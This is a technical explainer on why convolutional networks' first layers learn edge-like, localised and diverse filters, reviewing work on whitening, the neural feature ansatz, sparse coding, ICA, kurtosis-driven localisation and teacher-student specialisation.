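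The first layer becomes sensitive to edges because it whitens its input. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the variation in a patch is in its overall brightness. Whitening reduces the response to what neighbouring pixels have in common and amplifies their differences. The layer therefore responds weakly to a plain wall and strongly to the wall's outline. Theories of biological vision had proposed that early neurons whiten their input to avoid transmitting the same information many times. In the network's first layer, whitening is a by-product of using gradient descent to reduce classification error.

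Chowers and Weiss also proved that complete whitening makes the layer's outputs at different positions uncorrelated. In photographs, the correlation between colour values 10 pixels apart was above 0.5. Random filters hardly changed this correlation, but learned filters reduced it to about 0.2. Trained networks therefore whiten their input only partly, as the formula predicts for a finite number of training steps.

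### Filters and the gradient of the output

A competing explanation starts from the network's output and asks which changes to a patch affect it most. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, measured this with the gradient g, a list of how much the output changes when each value in the patch increases slightly. The outer product g gᵀ is a table of the products of all pairs of entries in g. Averaging it over all patches and images gives the average gradient outer product, G. If W is the matrix with one filter per row, their convolutional neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) is

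WᵀW ∝ G

The left side is the covariance of the filters, up to a constant and without subtracting the mean.

Suppose a patch has only two pixels and the output depends on the right one minus the left one. Every gradient is then a multiple of [-1, 1], and so G is a multiple of

```
 1 -1
-1  1
```

For WᵀW to be proportional to this table, every filter must also be a multiple of [-1, 1], the simplest edge kernel.

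The ansatz extends an earlier one for fully connected networks. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) tested that version on 121 tabular classification tasks and found median correlations above 0.85 between the two matrices. They also showed that the matrices can be used to identify what a network relies on. In a network trained to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces, both matrices gave the most weight to the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

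For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, Beaglehole and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-13, and high values in other VGG networks and in ResNets. Part of this agreement is built in. By the chain rule, the gradient for a patch is Wᵀs, where s is the gradient with respect to the filters' outputs. This means that

G = Wᵀ S W

where S is the average of s sᵀ. The filters appear on both sides of the ansatz, and if all neurons affected the output equally and independently, the ansatz would hold exactly for any weights, even random ones. In the ResNets, however, the correlation was lower before training than after it, so training does bring the two matrices closer.

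#### The first step of training

Beaglehole and colleagues proved the ansatz for a single step of gradient descent. They assumed squared error, first-layer weights that start at zero, and an output that initially depends equally on every patch position. After one step, every filter is a multiple of the same pattern:

v = Σ (label × patch)

where the sum runs over all patches in all training images. The gradient for any patch must also be a multiple of v, because the layer is sensitive to nothing else. Both WᵀW and G are therefore multiples of v vᵀ.

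Up to a constant, v is the same as b in Chowers and Weiss's derivation, so the two theories give the same first step. But this step does not produce edge detectors. If labels are unrelated to patches, v contains each component in proportion to λ, so the layer is most sensitive to overall brightness. In the linear network, finer patterns dominate only after many more steps, which the theorem does not cover.

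#### Edge detectors without a neural network

Beaglehole and colleagues also used G to learn features with a kernel machine, a method that labels a new image according to its similarity to every training image. An ordinary kernel machine has a fixed measure of similarity and learns no features. They fitted one to the training data, calculated G from its predictions, and used G to transform every patch so that differences with a larger effect on the predictions would count more in the comparison. They then refitted the machine and repeated the cycle several times.

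When the network was trained on photographs of house numbers, the leading eigenvectors of G (the patterns to which its predictions were most sensitive) looked like edge detectors. This is weak evidence, since smooth data tend to produce such patterns anyway. A better test applied the whole transformation to ImageNet photographs, which are larger and show quite different subjects. The transformation responded most strongly along the outlines of objects. Any transformation that suppresses uniform brightness would do this to some degree, so the test supports edge sensitivity but not a specific kind of edge filter.

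The next table shows how much the learned features contributed to accuracy. In the multi-layer version, Beaglehole and colleagues drew each layer's filters at random from a normal distribution with covariance G.

| Dataset | Fixed kernel | One learned layer | Several learned layers | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 81.4% | 85.0% | 87.3% | 84.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 91.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
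| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 86.0% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 29.8% |

The leading patterns resembled edge detectors for both house numbers and CIFAR-10. They improved predictions clearly for house numbers but only negligibly for CIFAR-10, so edge-like features can evidently emerge even where they hardly help.

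### Whether the labels matter

Beaglehole and colleagues concluded that edge detectors come from "the underlying nature of the task" and not from particular architectures. The kernel machine supports their claim about architectures. But if the task is to recognise objects or digits, the random-label experiments contradict their claim about the task, because those experiments removed it and kept the images.

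The ansatz is compatible with those experiments because it relates a network's filters to the network's own gradients and does not require meaningful labels. For the same reason, it cannot explain why a trained network's output depends on local differences. The theory of Chowers and Weiss attributes this dependence to the statistics of photographs combined with the order in which gradient descent learns patterns of different sizes.

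Real labels may still contribute. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose that early training picks out patterns whose strength is related to the label. They calculated the matrix

C = average of ( y · p pᵀ )

over all patches p in CIFAR-10, where the label y separates animals from vehicles. Its leading eigenvectors are the patterns whose strength differs most between the two groups. These included one sensitive to colour, followed by localised contrast filters and edge-like filters, and obtaining them took no gradient descent at all.

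This is consistent with the near-zero correlations that Chowers and Weiss measured between labels and individual components, because a tiny correlation can become detectable when averaged over millions of patches. But C is essentially the difference between animal and vehicle patch statistics, and almost any two groups of photographs would probably give gradient-like eigenvectors. With random labels, only chance differences would remain in C, so real label information can't produce the profile in that case.

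### Recent tests of the ansatz

Work from 2025 and 2026 has weakened the claim that filter covariance is proportional to G. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks without nonlinearities. They proved that, if the layers start out suitably balanced, WᵀW in the first layer equals G raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of layers, so the relation changes with depth.

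They also found a ReLU network for which no positive power of G is proportional to WᵀW. It computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with two neurons, each connected to one input, so WᵀW is zero off the diagonal. But if each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, both neurons are active for a quarter of the data. G and all its positive powers are therefore nonzero off the diagonal. Adding a third neuron with weights [1, 1] makes WᵀW exactly proportional to G, so the ansatz holds, even though this neuron doesn't contribute to the network's output.

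Mikhail Belkin, who helped to propose the ansatz, is also a co-author of a critique. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, call the ansatz an educated guess without a theoretical basis and derive an alternative. It applies to networks trained with weight decay, a penalty of strength d that pulls every weight towards zero. When training has fully converged, this pull exactly balances the gradient of the loss, and multiplying both sides of that balance by Wᵀ gives

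WᵀW = −(1/d) · average of ( gradient of the loss × inputᵀ )

where the gradient is taken with respect to the layer's input. In five-layer fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this generally matched the final weights better than G did.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case where the ansatz fails almost completely. The correct output is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but x₃ and x₄ are zero in nearly all the training examples. In those examples, only changes in x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so these inputs dominate G. But the weights for x₃ and x₄ must be larger, because their product has a coefficient 50 times as great. In a trained network, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and G was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the alternative formula. However, the alternative matches the weights poorly during most of training, so it explains little about how filters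 develop.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports a less extreme failure in ReLU networks after long training. The leading directions of G aligned well with the input directions that mattered for the task, and those input directions accounted for 83% to 90% of G's total strength but only 29% to 50% of the weights'. The shares would be equal if the two matrices were proportional. The experiment did not test whether some power of G would fit better.

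These tests show that the ansatz is an approximate regularity, not a law of training. However, none of them used a convolutional first layer, where the measured correlations remain high.

### Why neither theory identifies an edge detector

The energy profile and the ansatz have a limitation in common that better measurements would not remove. Take a layer's filters W and replace each filter with a mixture of all of them, using a rotation matrix R to set the proportions. A rotation satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

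(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

The rotation does not change the covariance on the left side of the ansatz or the energy profile, which depends on the filters only through WᵀW. The matrix G also stays the same if the next operation reverses the rotation, because the output then depends on each patch exactly as before.

A layer with two filters for a row of three pixels shows how much this leaves open. One version of the layer has the edge kernel [-1, 0, 1] and the averaging kernel [1, 1, 1]. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives [0, 1, 2]/√2 and [2, 1, 0]/√2. Both versions have the same WᵀW:

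```
2 1 0
1 1 1
0 1 2
```

| Filter | Flat patch (8 8 8) | Edge (2 8 8) |
|---|---|---|
| [-1, 0, 1] | 0 | 6 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 24 | 18 |
| [0, 1, 2]/√2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| [2, 1, 0]/√2 | 17.0 | 8.5 |

The original layer contains a neuron that responds to the edge but not to the flat patch. In the rotated layer, neither neuron responds more strongly to the edge than to the flat patch. For any patch, the sum of the squared responses is the same in both layers. It is 576 for the flat patch and 360 for the edge. A map of a layer's total response can therefore highlight every outline in a photograph even if no single neuron is an edge detector.

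These analyses describe the layer as a whole rather than its individual neurons. Chowers and Weiss list this as an advantage because it lets them compare networks whose individual neurons differ. Beaglehole and colleagues note that WᵀW determines what a layer extracts only up to rotation and reflection. Dandi and colleagues describe the basic objects of their theory as directions, "not necessarily individual neurons". In their approximation of early training, each neuron's filter is a random mixture of the selected patterns, in proportions set by its starting weights.

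Such mixtures appeared when Maennel and colleagues trained 70 networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The principal components of all the first-layer filters taken together matched those of the image patches, but the match was not obvious in individual filters.

Rotating the first-layer filters into mixtures of one another changes what a real network computes, because ReLU acts on each neuron's output separately. Something in training on real photographs also favours particular filters, since AlexNet's are recognisable Gabor functions and not random mixtures. Covariances cannot explain why Gabor filters are favoured, because every direction in a whitened patch has the same variance.

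Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, measured excess kurtosis, which does distinguish between these directions. It is zero for a normal distribution and positive if most values are close to zero and a few are very large. An edge filter applied to photographs gives such values because most patches contain no strong edge. In three networks trained on ImageNet, the average excess kurtosis of the first-layer filters' outputs started near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, the first recognisable Gabor filters appeared during the same period. Ricci and colleagues also found that the finished filters look less like principal components than like the filters from independent component analysis, which searches for the least normally distributed directions. They consider it an open question how such filters emerge in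 a deep network trained as a whole.

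## How a neuron's weights become concentrated in one small region

A neuron in a fully connected layer has a weight for every pixel, yet under some conditions training leaves it with large weights in one small region and weights near zero elsewhere. Many of AlexNet's filters also occupy only part of their 11×11 window. A 3×3 kernel is local because its designers gave it only nine positions, but the architecture doesn't force localisation in these other cases, so the cause must lie in the data and the way the network learns. Whitening alone cannot explain it, because whitening does not favour localised filters over mixtures of them.

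### Sparse coding

The older explanation comes from models of the visual cortex. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, built each image patch from a set of learned patterns, where pattern φ(i) has strength a(i). They looked for patterns that could describe every patch accurately with only a few strengths far from zero, which is known as sparse coding. Leaving out a scaling constant, their algorithm minimised

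E = Σ ( patch − Σ a(i) φ(i) )² + λ Σ log( 1 + a(i)² )

The first term is the squared error of the description, summed over all pixels. The second is a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns, and λ sets its weight. For example, two strengths of 1 give a penalty of 2 log 2, or 1.39. A single strength of √2 has the same sum of squares but gives a penalty of only log 3, or 1.10.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns of 16×16 pixels on ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Nearly all the patterns became localised and oriented, much like the receptive fields of simple cells, although the training formula has no term for location or orientation.

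They also tested the algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images built from a few bright or dark pixels, and gratings that covered the whole patch from images built from a few striped gratings. Sparse coding therefore recovers the patterns that make up the images and has no built-in preference for localised ones. In photographs, a few localised, oriented patterns evidently describe a patch well.

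Principal components cannot reveal this structure. Olshausen and Field computed them for images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as photographs but with randomised phases, which destroys the edges. The components looked identical to those from photographs.

### Independent component analysis

Also in 1996, Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters in *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes* by making the outputs as independent of one another as possible. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated but not independent, because x determines x².

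*The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) compares three sets of filters that all give uncorrelated outputs. Principal component analysis produces wave-like filters that cover the whole image patch. A second method produces one filter per pixel, each with a centre one pixel wide and a surround of the opposite sign. Independent component analysis (ICA) produces filters of intermediate size, most of them oriented.

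Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 ICA filters on 17,595 patches from four pictures of trees and leaves. Of these filters, 106 were oriented, 37 were localised checkerboards and one was uniform, so independence does not produce only edge filters. The average excess kurtosis of the outputs was 10.04 for ICA, compared with 4.5 for the one-pixel filters and 3.74 for principal components. The ICA filters therefore had the strongest tendency to respond weakly to most patches and strongly to a few.

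### One learning rule behind both methods

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, argued that these methods work for the same reason. In Hebbian learning, a connection changes according to the activity of the neurons at its two ends. For a neuron with weights w and input x, their general rule is

change in w ∝ x · f(w · x)

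and the weights are rescaled to a fixed length. If f is a straight line, the neuron learns the leading principal component, or nothing in particular if the input is already white. If f is curved, the neuron also becomes sensitive to the shape of the distribution of w · x, beyond its variance.

Sparse coding with one neuron follows this rule, and the curve comes from the neuron's response. In ICA, the neuron is linear and the curve comes from the learning rule. Both methods multiply the input by a curved function of the weighted sum.

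Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on whitened patches of photographs. Seven produced localised, oriented filters, and reversing the sign of any of these seven produced random-looking patterns. The linear function produced no selectivity, and two symmetric functions produced localised filters without an orientation. A single neuron could learn a localised filter, so localisation does not require competition between neurons, although competition does make them learn different filters.

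Whitening affected how localised the learned filters were. On incompletely whitened images, a network of four neurons learned patterns that covered most of the patch, and only networks of 50 or 1000 neurons learned more localised filters.

Many learning rules produce Gabor-like filters, so these filters are poor evidence for any particular rule. Their presence in AlexNet does not show that AlexNet is doing sparse coding or ICA. A classifier's gradient also multiplies the input by a number, but that number depends on the labels, through the error signal from later layers.

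#### Filters learned without labels

Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019), in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, tested how much accuracy a network loses if its filters never receive that error signal. For each patch, they made the filter with the strongest response more like the patch and one lower-ranked filter slightly less like it. They then froze the filters and trained only a classifier on top. The table compares the error rates with those of similar networks trained end to end, in which the labels also shaped the filters.

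| Test | Filters trained without labels | Trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one filter size | 27.80% | 27.11% |
| CIFAR-10, several filter sizes | 23.40% | 22.57% |
| ImageNet reduced to 32×32 pixels | 84.13% | 79.72% |

Labels made little difference on CIFAR-10 and a somewhat larger difference on ImageNet. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the networks with unlabelled filters also normalised every patch and used a much steeper nonlinearity.

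The filters learned without labels included oriented edges, corners and patches of colour. Grinberg and colleagues found that they were smoother than filters trained end to end and looked very different from those of AlexNet and ResNet-18, though these networks are deeper and were trained on larger images. Networks can therefore reach similar accuracy with different filters. All the filters had small windows from the start, so the experiment does not explain how weights become concentrated in one region.

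### A classification task that produces localised weights

Sparse coding and ICA explicitly optimise for sparse or independent outputs, but an ordinary classifier is trained only to predict the correct labels. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, designed a task in which a fully connected classifier still learns localised weights.

Each artificial image starts as a smooth random pattern z of normally distributed values. Along a row, the correlation between two values at distance d is exp(−(d/ξ)²), so a larger ξ gives broader light and dark areas. Each value then passes through an S-shaped curve:

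x = erf( g·z/√2 ) / Z

The error function erf levels off at −1 and 1, and the constant Z keeps the variance at 1. If g is small, the curve is almost straight over the relevant range and the pixel values stay close to normally distributed. If g is large, most pixels end up near one of two extreme values, with sharp borders between light and dark areas.

The images were 28 pixels wide and came in two classes, with a correlation length ξ of 2.8 or 5.6 pixels. A network with 100 hidden neurons, each connected to all 784 pixels, learned to tell the classes apart with over 98% accuracy. About half the neurons developed localised weights and detected the longer correlations. The others developed weights with wave patterns that extended across the image, and detected the shorter correlations.

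Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation by the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ w(i)⁴ / ( Σ w(i)² )²

If n weights are equally large and the rest are zero, the IPR is 1/n, so it is 1 for a single nonzero weight and about 0.001 for 784 equal ones. The IPR doesn't depend on the weights' positions, so ten equally large weights have the same IPR whether they are scattered across the image or clustered together. To see whether the large weights form a single region, one also has to look at where they are.

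#### The Gaussian control

To find out which property of the images mattered, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on normally distributed images that had the same covariance between pixels in each class but lacked the sharp borders. The network was only slightly less accurate, yet none of its neurons developed localised weights. The localisation therefore cannot be explained by the covariance or by the principal components, which are computed from it.

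They traced the effect further in a simplified model with one neuron, splitting the learning equation into a part that depends on the covariance and a part that depends on the fourth-order cumulant. This cumulant measures how groups of four pixels vary together beyond what their covariance implies, and it is zero for normally distributed data. When they removed the cumulant, the weights no longer became localised.

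#### Localised weights that cover the image

The localised neurons were centred on different parts of the image. In a one-dimensional version with enough neurons, their weights together covered the whole input. The weights of five randomly chosen neurons also had nearly the same shape once they were lined up, so the network had learned something close to a convolution.

A convolutional network trained on the one-dimensional task learned filters of much the same shape, and that shape hardly changed when Ingrosso and Goldt varied the kernel width from 9 to 59 positions. This result is the most relevant to ordinary convolutional networks because it suggests that a filter can stay small even when its kernel could hold a larger one.

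### How one neuron's weights become localised

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived an equation for this process. They studied a single ReLU neuron without a bias, which should output 1 for inputs with long correlations and 0 for inputs with short ones. With squared error and very small training steps, its weights initially follow

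(2/τ) · dw/dt = φ( Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w) ) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁) w

where τ is the learning rate and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the short-correlation and long-correlation inputs. Multiplying w by Σ₁ replaces each weight with a weighted sum of the weights around it. The square root scales the results to lie between −1 and 1, and the function φ then acts on each position separately. The last term keeps the weights from growing without limit.

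Lufkin and colleagues call φ the amplifier. If X is the value of a single input in the long-correlation class, then

φ(a) = average of X · erf( X·a / √(2(1 − a²)) )

Training pulls the weights towards the long-correlation inputs that activate the neuron, so the pull at one position is the average of X, the input's value there, over those inputs. For a given X, the rest of the weighted sum is approximately normally distributed because it has many small parts. The formula therefore uses erf to give the probability that the total is positive, which is when the neuron is active.

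For inputs with variance 1, a short expansion shows what the distribution of X does:

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) · ( a − k·a³/6 )

where k is the excess kurtosis of X. If k is negative, the amplifier curves upwards and gives a disproportionate boost to regions where the weights are already large. If k is positive, it curves downwards. The next table applies the full formula to a position with a = 0.2 and another with a = 0.8, which is four times as large.

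| Values of a single input | Excess kurtosis | φ(0.2) | φ(0.8) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | −2 | 0.162 | 0.818 | 5.1 |
| Normally distributed | 0 | 0.160 | 0.638 | 4.0 |
| 0 three quarters of the time, otherwise −2 or 2 | 1 | 0.158 | 0.496 | 3.1 |

With inputs of −1 and 1, the stronger position receives 5.1 times the push of the weaker one, so its lead grows. Because the last term of the equation restrains all the weights linearly, weak regions fall further behind until one dominates. With normally distributed inputs, the ratio is exactly 4, and no region gains a disproportionate advantage.

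The derivation assumes that distant inputs are nearly independent, that the statistics are the same at every position, and that every input is as likely as its negative. It also assumes that no single weight dominates the sum. This last assumption holds for random starting weights but fails once the weights are localised, so the equation describes the early stages of localisation better than the later ones.

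### Which inputs produce localised weights

Lufkin and colleagues compared several kinds of artificial input, including a family of distributions with adjustable kurtosis and the Ising model, a chain of −1s and 1s in which neighbouring values tend to match.

| Inputs | Excess kurtosis of single values | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ising model | −2 | Localised |
| Ingrosso and Goldt's inputs, large g | Close to −2 | Localised |
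| Ingrosso and Goldt's inputs, g near 0 | Close to 0 | Waves |
| Adjustable family, negative setting | Below 0 | Localised |
| Adjustable family, positive setting | Above 0 | Waves |

In simulations with 30 sets of random starting weights, the IPR was close to 1 when the kurtosis was clearly negative and near zero when it was positive, and it varied very little between runs. The starting weights therefore have little effect on whether a neuron becomes localised, but they determine where. For 28 sets of starting weights on Ising inputs, the equation predicted the exact position of the largest weight in 26 cases and was far off in the other two. The predicted peaks were also less sharp than the simulated ones.

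#### Elliptical distributions

Kurtosis alone does not determine whether a neuron's weights become concentrated in one region if distant inputs depend on one another. In an elliptical distribution, points of equal probability density lie on an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. Examples include the normal distribution and Student's t-distribution, which can have very heavy tails.

For these distributions, the average of the inputs that activate the neuron is exactly proportional to Σ₁w. The pull on the weights is then linear, as with normally distributed inputs. Training can only settle where

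c · Σ₁w = (Σ₀ + Σ₁) w

for some number c. Since the statistics are the same at every position, each matrix simply rescales a wave by a factor that depends on its frequency. In general only one frequency satisfies the equation for a given c, so the weights end up as a single wave across the whole input.

Lufkin and colleagues confirmed this for three elliptical distributions, where fitted waves differed from the learned weights by 4% to 10%. For one of these, a t-distribution, the neuron's weighted sum has infinite kurtosis. A very heavy-tailed output is therefore not enough to make weights localised, even though localised filters learned from photographs typically produce outputs with high kurtosis.

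#### More than one neuron

Simulations with ten hidden neurons mostly agreed with the theory. When the output weights were fixed, the neurons became sharply localised at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and learned slow waves at 3.28. When the output weights could also change and the excess kurtosis was −1.17, three of the four neurons shown were localised, though less sharply than a single neuron would be, and the fourth learned a wave.

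ICA found localised filters for inputs with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where the theory predicts that a ReLU neuron would not develop a localised one. ICA looks for any departure from a normal distribution, but the ReLU neuron in this task develops a localised filter only if the departure is in one particular direction.

### From artificial inputs to photographs

It is unclear whether photographs meet this theory's condition for localisation, which requires negative excess kurtosis. After whitening, the pixels of Bell and Sejnowski's photographs had an average excess kurtosis of 4.5, but the theory does not strictly apply to whitened photographs, because whitening removes the correlations that the task depends on. Lufkin and colleagues did not test photographs.

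The excess kurtosis of the neurons' weighted sums fell below zero in Ingrosso and Goldt's network as the weights became localised, but rose in AlexNet as the Gabor filters formed. Both changes moved the outputs away from a normal distribution, but this does not establish that the same mechanism caused them.

Fully connected networks trained to classify real images usually do not develop localised weights at all. Ingrosso and Goldt note that other researchers achieved this only with special techniques, such as removing many of the weights. The number of inputs may be one obstacle. Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, studied how long a single Hebbian neuron takes to find one of K hidden patterns among N inputs. Random starting weights are almost at right angles to every pattern when N is large, and the learning signal is very weak there. The learning time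 grows as

N² / log K

for patterns whose strengths have a lopsided distribution, and as N³ / (log K)² if the distribution is symmetric. If K equals N, going from 100 inputs to 200 multiplies the time by about 3.5 in the lopsided case and 6 in the symmetric one. Simulations matched the formula for lopsided distributions.

Ricci and colleagues similarly proved that the number of examples standard stochastic gradient descent needs to find one non-normal direction in artificial data grows with the cube of the number of inputs, d, up to logarithmic factors. Real photographs may require fewer examples. A popular ICA algorithm needed about d⁴ examples on artificial data but made progress on ImageNet patches with only 2d², probably because photographs are so far from normally distributed.

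Brito suggests that this scaling could explain why small kernels help convolutional networks. If the milder formula applied to deep networks trained with labels, a neuron connected to all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image would take about 85,000 times as long to learn as an AlexNet filter with 363 weights. No one has shown that it does apply to these networks, where the error signal also depends on all the later layers. Slow learning is a reason for designers to choose small kernels, but it does not cause the weights inside a kernel to become localised.

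The theory's most important omission for edge detection is that it does not explain orientation. The localised neurons in Lufkin and colleagues' model have no preferred orientation or phase, so they resemble blob detectors more than Gabor filters. Passing the inputs through a centre-surround filter first gave the learned weights separate positive and negative regions, like those of an edge filter, but the researchers found this case difficult to analyse. Sparse coding learns Gabor filters from artificial images if those images are made of Gabor functions. Ricci and colleagues regard it as an open challenge to devise artificial data from which localised, oriented filters can be learned.

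## How neurons in the same layer come to respond to different inputs

All the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs and follow the same learning rule. A single neuron can learn a localised filter on its own, but if the neurons start out identical, they all learn the same one.

### Identical neurons stay identical

Suppose neuron k has incoming weights w(k), a bias b(k) and an outgoing weight v(m, k) to each neuron m in the next layer. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and let e(m) be the rate at which L changes when the weighted sum of neuron m increases. For one training example with input x, the gradients are

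∂L/∂w(k) = s(k) · [ Σ e(m) v(m, k) ] · x

∂L/∂b(k) = s(k) · Σ e(m) v(m, k)

∂L/∂v(m, k) = e(m) · a(k)

where a(k) is the neuron's activation, the sums run over m, and s(k) is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if ReLU has set it to zero.

Suppose two neurons have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. They have the same activation for every input, so a and s are equal, and every term on the right-hand side is the same for both. Each training step therefore changes them by the same amount, and they stay identical throughout training. The same argument applies in a convolutional layer, where the gradients also add up over image positions. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, state this as a general result that holds for any learning rate and any choice of training examples.

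Two identical neurons are equivalent to one neuron with doubled outgoing weights, so a layer of 64 identical neurons would be no more capable than a layer of one. A difference in any of the three quantities is enough to make the neurons learn differently. If only the outgoing weights differ, for example, the incoming weights receive different gradients at the first training step.

Neurons in the same layer usually come to respond to different inputs because they start with different random weights, but other sources of variation work too. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, built a deep convolutional network whose neurons all started with identical features, and it still reached high accuracy on standard benchmarks. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, in an order that varies, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on the order. These rounding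 errors made the neurons diverge. In an earlier version, *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019), the researchers also tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. With a dropout rate of 1%, the network matched one that started with standard random weights, and both were more than 95% accurate.

The proof is still correct, since it assumes exact arithmetic and no dropout. But a rounding error is tiny, and the filters in a trained layer are very different from one another, so something in training must make small differences grow.

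### The plateau

Researchers study this growth with a pair of networks called the teacher and the student. The teacher has fixed weights and labels random inputs. The student has the same kind of architecture and learns to reproduce the labels. Since the teacher's weights are known, one can measure exactly what each student neuron has learned. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, use the overlap

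R(i, n) = w(i) · w*(n) / N

where w(i) holds the weights of student neuron i, w*(n) those of teacher neuron n, and N is the number of inputs.

In one experiment, a student network with four sigmoid neurons, whose activation levels off at both ends, learned to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with four neurons. The error fell at first, then stayed almost constant for a long time. During this plateau, every student neuron had roughly the same overlap with every teacher neuron, so all four had learned the same average of the teacher neurons. Then each student neuron became strongly correlated with a single teacher neuron, and the error dropped sharply.

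A small example with ReLU shows why student neurons can learn the average of the teacher's weights. The teacher has two neurons and computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). On the plateau, both student neurons have the weights [½, ½].

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Teacher | Student on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The student is right whenever the two inputs have the same sign. To improve on the rest, its neurons must become different.

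Suppose they separate a little, to [½ + d, ½ − d] and [½ − d, ½ + d]. This changes the output only when x₁ + x₂ is so close to zero that one neuron is on and the other is off. With d = 0.1, the activations for the input (2, −1) go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, so the output is still 1. For (1, −1), the output rises from 0 to 0.2, which is closer to the correct value of 1.

The share of inputs affected is proportional to d, and so is the typical improvement for each of them. The total error therefore falls in proportion to d², and the gradient that drives the neurons apart is proportional to d. At d = 0 there is no gradient at all, in agreement with the proof above. Otherwise the difference grows like compound interest, slowly at first and then very fast:

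d(t) ≈ d(0) · exp(ct)

where c is a growth rate that stays roughly constant while d is small. This explains why rounding errors are enough. At a constant rate, a difference of one part in ten million takes only about 3.5 times as long to reach full size as a difference of one part in a hundred.

#### Students with too many neurons

Real networks probably have more neurons than they strictly need. Goldt and colleagues imitated this by giving a student five neurons and its teacher only two, with the outgoing weights fixed. The sigmoid student specialised clearly. Its surplus neurons had no teacher neuron to match and merely picked up random noise in the labels. For small learning rates, Goldt and colleagues derived the final error as

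error ≈ (σ²η / 2π) · ( L + M/√3 )

where σ is the strength of the noise, η the learning rate, L the number of surplus neurons and M the number of teacher neurons. Each surplus neuron adds 1 to the bracket, and each neuron with a proper job adds only 0.58.

In the ReLU student, by contrast, all five neurons kept some overlap with the teacher's. One reason may be that several ReLU neurons can easily represent the same feature together. Since ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z) = ReLU(z), two weak copies are exactly equivalent to one strong neuron, and training does not favour the single neuron. We should therefore not expect one neuron per feature in an oversized ReLU layer.

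### How much data specialisation takes

Specialisation also depends on the amount of training data. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculated how much a ReLU student needs when it has as many neurons as its teacher. They measure the data by the ratio

α = P / (N · K)

where P is the number of training examples, N the number of inputs and K the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron has N weights, so α is the number of examples per adjustable weight.

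Below a critical value of α, the student neurons are statistically interchangeable, and the error stays at 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, however much data the student has seen. Above it, each student neuron begins to favour one teacher neuron. The critical value is

α_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

Here β is the "inverse temperature", which describes how strictly the student's weights must fit the training examples. At β = 5, the student needs about 1.83 examples per weight. As β grows, the first term vanishes and α_c tends to about 0.57, which would be about 11,400 examples for a student with 1,000 inputs and 20 hidden neurons (20,000 weights).

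With ReLU neurons, the transition is continuous. Let Δ be the overlap of a student neuron with its own teacher neuron minus its overlap with any other. Just above the critical value α_c, Δ grows from zero in proportion to √(α − α_c), so neurons with only slightly more data than they need to specialise do so weakly. With sigmoid neurons, Δ jumps to a sizeable value at the transition, and near it a network can remain stuck in the unspecialised state even though a better, specialised one exists.

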